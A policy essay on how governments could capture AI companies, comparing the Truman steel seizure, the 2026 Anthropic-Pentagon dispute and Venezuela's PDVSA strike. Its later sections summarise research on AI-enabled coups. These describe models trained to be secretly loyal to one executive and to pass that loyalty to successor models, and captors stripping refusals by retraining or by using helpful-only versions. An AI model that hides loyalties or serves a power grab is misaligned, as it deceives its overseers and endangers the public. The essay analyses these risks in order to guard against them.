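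The companies obeyed at once, under protest, and were in court the next day. On 30 April a district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended that order within hours. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 and 13 May and ruled against Truman on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Truman returned the mills the same day. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

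In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court that a president can seize private property only with authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorised Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in labour disputes. The government also argued that Truman could act as commander-in-chief. Black replied that taking over property to stop a strike was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

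Truman had a lawful alternative in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which would have let him order the strikers back to work for eighty days, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had passed that law over his veto, and unions disliked it.

The vote was six to three, but the majority agreed on less than this suggests. Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, notes that only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority in a statute or the Constitution. The others left more room for emergencies. Lawyers now rely mostly on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who had been the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, divided presidential actions into three categories:

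1. **Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest, because it includes everything Congress can delegate as well as the president's own powers.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president has only his own powers, but he and Congress may share authority, or it may be unclear which of them has it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend more on events than on legal theory.
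3. **The action conflicts with what Congress wants.** The president's power is at its lowest, and a court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could take property and Truman had not followed them. The ruling therefore gives private companies only limited protection. If Congress passed a law letting the president take over data centres in an emergency, seizing them would fall into the first category. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives presidents some authority of this kind by letting them direct private production for national defence.

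### Who could go to court

The steel companies knew immediately that they had lost control of their mills, and they could afford a legal team led by John W. Davis, a former presidential candidate. In the telegraph and telephone programmes, customers lost privacy without knowing it. The companies knew but had little reason to sue, since cooperating did them almost no harm unless the public found out. A judge examined the steel seizure within a day, but none examined SHAMROCK in thirty years, although it was at least as doubtful legally. Section 605 appeared to forbid SHAMROCK, and Congress had not passed the amendment that would have allowed it.

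Courts indirectly limited the secret surveillance once. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. The next year, prosecutors dropped a criminal case to avoid revealing how the NSA had intercepted some defendants' messages. The Attorney General questioned whether the watch list was legal, and the NSA stopped using it that autumn. SHAMROCK continued for another year and a half.

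Having few companies made secret cooperation easier, because officials had fewer people to persuade and to trust with the secret. Whether concentration affected the outcome in steel is much less clear. Large companies could pay for a lawsuit more easily than small ones, but the ruling would have protected a small mill just as well. A democratic government that wanted help from AI companies would therefore have good reason to ask privately before trying to seize anything. Once a dispute is public, a company can sue, as Anthropic did in 2026 after its dispute with the Department of Defense.

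All of this depends on the government obeying judges. The Supreme Court could not have forced Sawyer out of the steel mills, and Truman returned them because he accepted its authority. Jackson pointed to the Weimar constitution's emergency powers, which Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to use to suspend civil rights, and doubted that any ruling could keep power with a Congress that failed to act wisely and in time. A government that controls its judges, as Fujimori's largely did when it took over Channel 2, can use the courts to take companies over, and can seize openly what American officials had to request in secret. Concentrated ownership would still save such a government some work, because it would have fewer boards to replace and fewer buildings to occupy, but the American cases don't show how much.

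## Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Two federal courts have since disagreed about how much of the government's response was legal.

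The department negotiated for months, argued its case before judges, and says it wanted only lawful uses, so the dispute doesn't show a government escaping elections or courts. But a government with worse intentions could pressure an AI company in the same ways, and the dispute gives some idea of how well this pressure works when other companies sell a similar product.

### The contract and the two limits

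The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That summer the department also made agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to the same amount.

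Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms and allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see what officials typed into Claude, so it might never have found out if they had broken the limits. It also could not alter the model or switch it off once the department had installed it.

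In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers in a memorandum that required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

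### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department's partners and other agencies from working with it, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

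Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

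Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations and written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, but the two sides did not reach an agreement.

### What each side was defending

The department objected to a supplier having any say in how the military uses its tools. Its position is that elected officials should decide this, within the law. Hegseth wrote that the decision belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Still, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose.

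In one of his declarations in the lawsuit, Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. An officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for that, which makes the objection easier to understand. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a vendor of essential AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

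Anthropic's argument about weapons was mostly technical. It did not think Claude could yet do the work reliably, and a mistake could kill people. Its argument about surveillance was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them. The NSA's bulk collection of internet metadata, which the government treated as lawful until its own lawyers objected in 2004, gives the surveillance argument some support.

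A clause allowing any lawful use lets the government's lawyers make the first judgement about what is lawful. But if vendors set the limits, the military's options depend on who happens to run the best AI company, and voters can't remove those people. Anthropic partly addressed this second problem by offering several times to help the department switch suppliers, so the department never had to accept Anthropic's limits to get AI.

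The two sides also describe the limits differently. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's order describes only two remaining restrictions, and neither is that broad.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on 9 March the company went to two courts.

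Lin's case, in San Francisco, concerned a 2010 law meant to stop an "adversary" from sabotaging or subverting sensitive military systems. She temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

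The government based its claim of a sabotage risk on Michael's four-page memorandum, written after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. The department at first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but later dropped this claim and argued that the company might tamper with future versions. Lin also thought that officials' behaviour didn't fit their stated fear. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger, and Michael had kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

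Anthropic lost one claim, which relied on the Supreme Court's ruling in the steel seizure case. Lin decided that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority by telling agencies to stop using a product.

On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

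Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority relied partly on tasks Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

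| Measure | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin found it was unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic | The government conceded that no statute authorised it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

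The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law it was applying did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. That explains how the company could count as a risk under one law but not the other. The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive, since Lin found retaliation and the majority rejected that claim.

The remaining designation is narrower than what Trump and Hegseth announced. It lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but it doesn't cover the rest of the government or contractors' other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had stretched a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security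 risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Priority orders

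The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fulfil them ahead of other orders. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025. Hegseth's threat went much further, because he wanted to use the act to change what a company would let its customer do.

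The department never issued such an order to Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the act would support one. A priority order clearly determines which customer is served first, but it is less clear that it can make a company drop a term that it applies to every customer. The answer might also depend on whether the limits are in the contract or in the model. Lin found that Anthropic's policy for the department was purely contractual, in which case an order could remove the limits by changing the contract's text. The Washington judges emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, and to remove those, the company's engineers would have to train the model differently, perhaps against their will.

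The government would have a much stronger argument for compelling Anthropic if it were the only capable supplier. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many alternatives, and Trump wrote of its technology that "we don't need it". Officials who say this will find it awkward to tell a court that national defence requires them to compel the company.

### Exclusion from contracts

The department could always have ended its contract, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose another vendor. Losing the contract alone would not have hurt Anthropic much, since it was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its revenue in 2026 alone by "multiple billions of dollars". Even two billion would be ten times the contract's maximum value. Anthropic had an interest in making its estimate large, but the difference is too big for this to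 matter.

Most of the threat came from other companies' fear of losing their own government work. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Hegseth's ban on any commercial activity with Anthropic would have been even worse for the company if contractors had followed it literally. Amazon and Google, its main sources of computing power, both sell cloud services to the military, so they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which can't run Claude without data centres. Lin's injunction blocked the ban after 27 days, so they were never forced to choose. She also pointed out that the department could have enforced the ban without a formal penalty, by quietly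 not renewing contracts with companies that ignored it.

This is the dispute's best support for the claim that concentrated compute makes capture easier. If fifty companies owned large data centres, some would probably have no military business to lose, and Anthropic could have rented from them. When a few companies own most of the compute and all of them sell to the government, an official can threaten an AI developer's survival without owning any chips. The threat requires no new law if the cloud companies comply voluntarily.

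Now that Anthropic is a listed company, officials can also affect it through its share price. The day after its stock market debut, Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply-chain risk. The shares had closed at $97.17 on their first day, and Freedom Bunker reports that they dipped to about $83.46 the next morning, close to the offer price of $83. They were already falling before his interview, so it may have had little to do with the drop.

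### Taking control with compensation

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that control of an AI company might cost far less than the company itself.

He starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take them all for $200 million. It could also take 51% of them for $102 million and control the company just as well, because it could then choose the directors and replace the managers.

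Two of Anthropic's shares give their holders control over the company but no claim to its economic value. One, Class T, belongs to a trust and lets it appoint a majority of the board. The other, Class F, belongs to a company controlled by the founders and carries 50.1% of the votes. A government that took both shares would control Anthropic without taking anything the other shareholders own.

Porcaro doesn't estimate what the two shares would cost. He says only that it would probably be more than nothing and might be well below the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to list. To illustrate the stakes, suppose his imaginary company also had two such shares and a court valued control at 5% of the whole company.

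| What the government takes | Imaginary company | Anthropic at $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| All the shares | $200 million | $1.4 trillion |
| 51% of the shares | $102 million | $714 billion |
| Only the two controlling shares, at 5% | $10 million | $70 billion |

The 5% is only an illustration. If a court valued control at 20%, the government would have to pay $280 billion for Anthropic, which would still be less than half the price of a majority of ordinary shares.

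American courts usually measure compensation by what the owner loses rather than what the government gains, which helps Porcaro's argument. The trust would lose the power to choose directors, but no income. Ordinary shareholders would probably claim that the seizure had destroyed the value of their investment. Porcaro thinks their case might be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit. The company has also warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

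He admits several obstacles. A president who acted without approval from Congress might lose in court, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. Shareholders would sue over the price, and minority owners might argue that the government had in effect taken their property too. Judges might be sceptical of a novel approach. Engineers could leave, and the market would react. The need for approval from Congress is probably the most serious legal obstacle, but a government with a loyal majority could remove it more easily than the others.

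Other companies have a similar weakness. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but has 61% of the votes, and a nonprofit with 26% of OpenAI's stock appoints OpenAI's whole board. Besley and Prat expected companies with many shareholders to be the hardest to influence, but at Anthropic a government would have to deal with only the founders and the trust. Concentrated control can also help a company resist government pressure, since investors who would prefer the military's money can't outvote them.

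Porcaro describes a risk and doesn't recommend a seizure. Some people do want the state to take charge, usually for safety or security. Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, called for nationalisation in Politico in 2023 because he thought the technology too dangerous to leave to private companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence or protect it from China, but thought the government could work through contractors without formally nationalising them.

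Neither wants to help a government escape limits on its power. But if the companies were nationalised, a later authoritarian government would not have to take them from their owners, just as Hitler did not have to take German radio from private owners because the state already held a majority share.

### One supplier refuses and another agrees

The department needed only one willing supplier, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours. How much the department gained depends on OpenAI's terms. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If he was right, OpenAI gave the department what Anthropic had withheld. But if the safety layer does restrict the department to some extent, the department may have accepted limits from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic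 for insisting on its own.

Anthropic survived its refusal. Its stock market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its commercial customers helped it survive, as did Lin's injunction, without which its losses might have been much larger.

If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the government could not have banned it without giving up the technology. The department would have had to accept the two limits, compel the company to drop them, or take it over. Even with other suppliers available, the department needed time to replace Claude. Trump's order allowed six months, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the department used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. Competition seems to have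 made it easy enough to punish Anthropic that the department did not need to try compulsion. It also meant that Anthropic's limits no longer had much effect on what the military could do with AI.

Events in April give a rough idea of how a scarcer product changes this. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, had begun deploying it. Michael later called Mythos "a separate national security moment". The government was still defending its ban on Anthropic in two courts.

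This suggests that a company has more bargaining power when the government can't get the same capability elsewhere, as we would expect from Galbraith's idea of countervailing power. But Mythos was mainly for defending computer systems, a use neither side objected to, and Lin had already blocked most of the ban when Anthropic announced Mythos. Nobody knows how the government would have reacted if Anthropic had attached an unwelcome limit to the model.

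Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that the punishment had made their members fear similar treatment without warning. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington, as did several technology industry associations. The public quarrel produced some of the joint resistance that the secret telegraph and telephone programmes had not, although a competitor still took the work.

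## Whether a seized company can run without its staff

A government that takes over a company gets its buildings, machines and contracts, but the staff can still stop work or leave. In December 2002, nearly half the employees of Venezuela's state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), went on strike, and their leaders hoped to force President Hugo Chávez from office. He dismissed thousands of employees, kept control of the company and remained president until he died in 2013.

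### The strike at PDVSA

Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976 and let foreign companies back in during the 1990s. The US Government Accountability Office's *Energy Security* (2006) reports that in 2001 the state oil company, PDVSA, pumped about 2.4 million of the country's 3.1 million barrels a day, and foreign companies pumped the rest. PDVSA accounted for about a third of Venezuela's GDP, half of the government's revenue and 80% of export earnings.

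The state already owned PDVSA, so Chávez had no shareholders to buy out or expropriate, but ownership had not given him control of the managers. He moved authority over the industry to a ministry and replaced experienced executives with political allies, which set off the strike. Kahn (2026), in *A dispatch from the oil crisis in Caracas*, recalls from his reporting that winter that the opposition expected shutting down PDVSA would quickly topple Chávez.

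The strike lasted 63 days. Former PDVSA officials said national output had fallen from 3.2 million barrels a day to 340,000, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez*. Outside companies produced half of what remained, so their output must have dropped too, probably because tankers had stopped and storage tanks were full. Because one company dominated the industry, its employees could halt nearly all of it.

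Chávez did not resign. PDVSA brought back retired workers and hired students, soldiers and people from nearby communities, and Hart Energy reports that it also took on 5,000 new employees on probation. Counts of the dismissals rose from up to 12,000 of 38,000 employees in February 2003 (The Christian Science Monitor, *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles*) to 18,000 in May (Fletcher 2003, *Leader says former PDVSA workers still hope to win battle*). GAO later put the figure at about 40% of some 40,000 employees, or 16,000. Dismissals were heaviest among the most skilled staff, and about 80% of the top managers and engineers lost their jobs, according to The World's *Understaffed and overextended* (2018).

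Production came back faster than many analysts had expected. By March 2003 even the government's critics accepted that it had reached about 2 million barrels a day, as the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. But it did not fully recover:

| Producer | Barrels a day in 2001 | Barrels a day in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| PDVSA | 2.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Foreign companies | 0.7 million | 1.1 million |
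| Total | 3.1 million | 2.6 million |

Venezuelan officials claimed an almost complete recovery, but GAO found that most available data contradicted them. Some experts told GAO that PDVSA had lost so much expertise that it could not issue invoices for contractors' services after the strike. Foreign companies, which had kept their staff, increased production over the same years, although some of the increase came from heavy-oil projects begun before the strike.

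The decline had other causes besides the dismissals. PDVSA had underspent on field maintenance since the early 1990s, and output from its older fields fell 20% to 25% a year without further work. The government also blamed sabotage by strikers, which former employees denied. Later, the government diverted money from investment and forced foreign companies to accept worse contracts. By the end of 2018, before American oil sanctions, output was barely 1.2 million barrels a day, according to the Baker Institute's *The Collapse and Upcoming Rise of Venezuela and Its Oil Industry*. The dismissals probably explain more of the fall by 2005 than of this later collapse. In *Weathering Collapse*, Hernández and Monaldi (2016) treat them as one of several causes, but one that left PDVSA with limited ability to operate effectively.

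### What Chávez gained

Corrales and Penfold (2016), in *The Chávez Revolution in Perspective*, argue that control of PDVSA let Chávez hand out oil money from 2004 without going through other political actors, and that the oil sector became "the regime's checking account". Officials told GAO that they had spent $3.7 billion of oil revenue directly on social programmes in 2004 and about $5 billion in 2005. According to *Wounded Tiger*, the first of these programmes appeared at almost the same time as the opposition gained the right to collect signatures for a recall referendum. Political considerations also influenced where the money went, according to *Clientelism and Social Funds* (2018). Chávez won the recall vote in August 2004 and was re-elected in 2006.

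PDVSA's money was only one reason for Chávez's success. Corrales and Penfold stress that checks on the president had begun to erode before the oil boom, and that he had wide electoral support. But they also think the boom would have strengthened him less if he had not controlled the company.

The government put PDVSA's losses from the strike at $12.8 billion, according to BNamericas' *Minister*, and Inter Press Service reported an estimated cost to the country of about 10% of GDP. Chávez was then lucky that oil prices more than doubled between 2003 and 2006. At twice the price, PDVSA's 1.5 million barrels a day would have brought in a quarter more than its 2.4 million had before the strike. If prices had stayed the same, its sales revenue would have fallen by more than a third.

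A government may accept a loss of this size because it cares more about who controls a company's proceeds than about how much the company produces. Chávez's task was also simpler because there was only one main company. With ten companies, strikers would have found it harder to organise stoppages, but he would have had to find new managers for all ten.

### How AI could replace the staff

Chávez still needed thousands of workers willing to serve him and able to run an oil industry. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, civil servants and oil workers, a leader would need only the systems' obedience, and a strike like the one at PDVSA would achieve little. The paper suggests that company executives, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely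 to attempt such a coup.

Forethought's first concern is a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to one person. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out illegal orders. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be this obedient by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But leaders have reasons to want obedience, and a war could lead an army to deploy systems before testing them properly. It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

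A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems could also tell those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including any that an army later buys. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. Today it would also be very hard to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing.

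Seizing an AI company could be less useful to a government if the company's models had hidden loyalties. The models might still serve the former chief executive, and the government would have reason to distrust the engineers best able to check.

The third danger is that only a few people could have access to the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design. If many groups had equally good systems, they could keep each other in check. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to fall as costs rise, and cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company that automated its research first could also pull far ahead of its competitors, and a government might merge several projects into one.

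Access could also narrow inside each company. Executives may keep the most dangerous capabilities from most employees, and once AI systems can do the research, the company will no longer need to give many researchers access. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies have a strong commercial reason to automate AI research, because researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers. They also expect companies to keep more of their best systems for internal use, where outsiders might not notice how much power the companies were accumulating.

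A government could capture AI for itself more easily if there were fewer leading projects and fewer people inside each one. It would need to control fewer companies to ensure that nobody else had comparable AI, and fewer people could object or talk to a journalist. SHAMROCK was similarly easier to hide because only two or three people at each telegraph company knew about it.

The argument depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Forethought considers systems that are better than the best human experts at the tasks needed to seize power, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 it wrote that such systems were far beyond existing AI, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. It estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, if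 each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Forethought thinks the danger would be significantly greater if there were only one leading project, but it doesn't assume that there will be.

A captor could benefit well before AI reaches this level. Each time AI takes over a job at an AI company, a captor needs one fewer loyal person to staff it, and one fewer employee can hold up the work by leaving.

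### How much of AI companies' work AI does

AI already writes much of the code at some AI companies. Stix and colleagues note that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024. They also quote Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. That was somewhat too optimistic, at least for his own company, Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. This figure is self-reported, as is the company's claim that the share was in the low single digits before February 2025.

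Writing code is only part of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so they call for more caution than a count of merged code. In the same month, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

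There is less independent evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging whether the result is any good.

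The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic could lose 80% of its engineers. If engineers used to spend 40% of their time writing code, AI that wrote 80% of the code would save only about a third of their work (0.4 × 0.8 = 32%). They would still have to decide what to build and check that it worked. PDVSA lost most of the people who made such decisions, and a similar loss would probably hurt an AI company badly in 2026.

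But the obstacle seems to be shrinking quickly, even if we discount the companies' figures heavily. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A government that waited until a company had automated most of its research would lose much less when the staff left. It might encourage the automation before seizing the company, since replacing workers to save money would attract less suspicion than dismissing them for disloyalty.

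### Running a model and training the next one

Whoever seized the company could run an existing model with very few of the original staff. They would need the weights, suitable chips, the software that serves the model to users, electricity, and technicians to keep the data centre working. Other organisations already run open-weight models without the developers' help. Anthropic could not switch off or alter Claude once the US Department of Defense had installed it.

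A model's weights don't wear out as an old oilfield does. If every researcher left on the day of the seizure, the model would be just as capable the next day. A captor would therefore avoid anything like PDVSA's near-total loss of output in December 2002, provided it could keep or hire enough technicians.

The captor would fall behind later, as other companies released better models. To keep up, it would need researchers to improve the methods and new chips to train larger models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third each year. Together these are equivalent to 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times more computing power each year, which gives a rough idea of how fast the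 captor would fall behind.

| What the captor can't get | Shortfall after one year | Shortfall after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3 times | 9 times |
| More computing power | 4.5 times | 20 times |
| Either | 13.5 times | 180 times |

The table assumes that competitors keep up these rates and that the captor makes no progress. Both assumptions probably exaggerate the gap, because the captor could learn from published research or start from a newer open-weight model. But the figures leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think could add another factor of three a year.

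Foreign suppliers would be harder to replace than researchers. An American government that seized every AI developer in the country would still depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands for new chips. Those suppliers, or their governments, could refuse to sell. AI that could do a software researcher's job would not give the government a chip factory, and building one would take years. The robots Forethought describes might eventually solve this problem, but they are among the technologies in its argument that are furthest from what exists today.

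How much this matters depends on what the captor wants. A model two years out of date could still read tax files or monitor private messages, and the people it watched could not escape by using a better one. Venezuela's government could similarly tolerate an oil company that performed badly, because it still produced enough to pay for the social programmes. But falling behind could be disastrous for a captor that wanted to hack a foreign army or defend against one.

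The number of AI companies affects how much a government is hurt by losing a seized company's staff. If the government only needs a capable model, other suppliers can make up for some of the loss, just as foreign companies made up almost half of PDVSA's lost production. If it wants to be the only one with advanced AI, other companies are a threat, because researchers who leave can take their knowledge to a competitor. Concentrated computing power would make that harder, because researchers who wanted to start a new company would need a great many chips and might have to rent them from the same few owners the government was already pressuring.

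### Models that refuse orders

If AI systems replace the people who might have refused an illegal order, developers could try to make the systems refuse instead. Forethought recommends this, among other measures. A model that refused to help rig an election or plan the arrest of opposition leaders could do some of what a principled civil servant does now, in every office that used it.

Developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, so a captor who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. This takes far less computing power than training a new model, and people who download open-weight models already do it. The captor might not even need to retrain the model. Forethought notes that employees at AI companies have access to "helpful-only" versions of models, with few safety guardrails. A government that seized the company's computers would probably find one.

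A regime that seized an AI company would still need a few people with the right skills, or an AI system that would do the work, to remove the safeguards from the company's models. Developers could train their research models to refuse this work, but a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing, would still do it. Companies could keep fewer copies of these versions and limit who can use them, though executives who had decided to cooperate with the regime could hand them over.

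A model's refusals offer more protection when the government is only a customer. A government that uses the model through the company's servers can't retrain it and has to ask the company to remove a safeguard, which would give employees a chance to object, resign or warn the public. That protection is much weaker if the company has already given the government a copy of the weights, or if AI has replaced most of those employees.

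## Whether spreading compute and models would make capture harder

AI supply could spread to more owners in four ways: more companies could reach the frontier, developers could publish more weights, public bodies could own compute, or other countries could build their own supply. Each could make it harder for a government to deny AI to its opponents, though some would help only slightly. None would do much to stop a government from obtaining AI for itself, and some would make that easier.

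### More frontier companies

The formulas for the two cases imply that if there were ten frontier developers instead of five, a government that wanted all of them to stop serving an opposition newspaper would be more likely to meet a refusal. They also imply that a government looking for one willing supplier would be more likely to find it. A government already has little trouble finding one among five, as when OpenAI agreed terms with the US Department of Defense within hours of Anthropic's refusal.

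A new developer adds little protection if it rents its computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because the government could press those three to cut off any developer that kept serving the newspaper. The newcomer would be a separate supplier only if it owned its chips or rented them from a company that the same officials couldn't pressure. Few newcomers could afford this. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. Governments sometimes subsidise compute for smaller developers, but a subsidy doesn't add another owner of compute if developers spend it with the same three cloud companies.

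### Open-weight models

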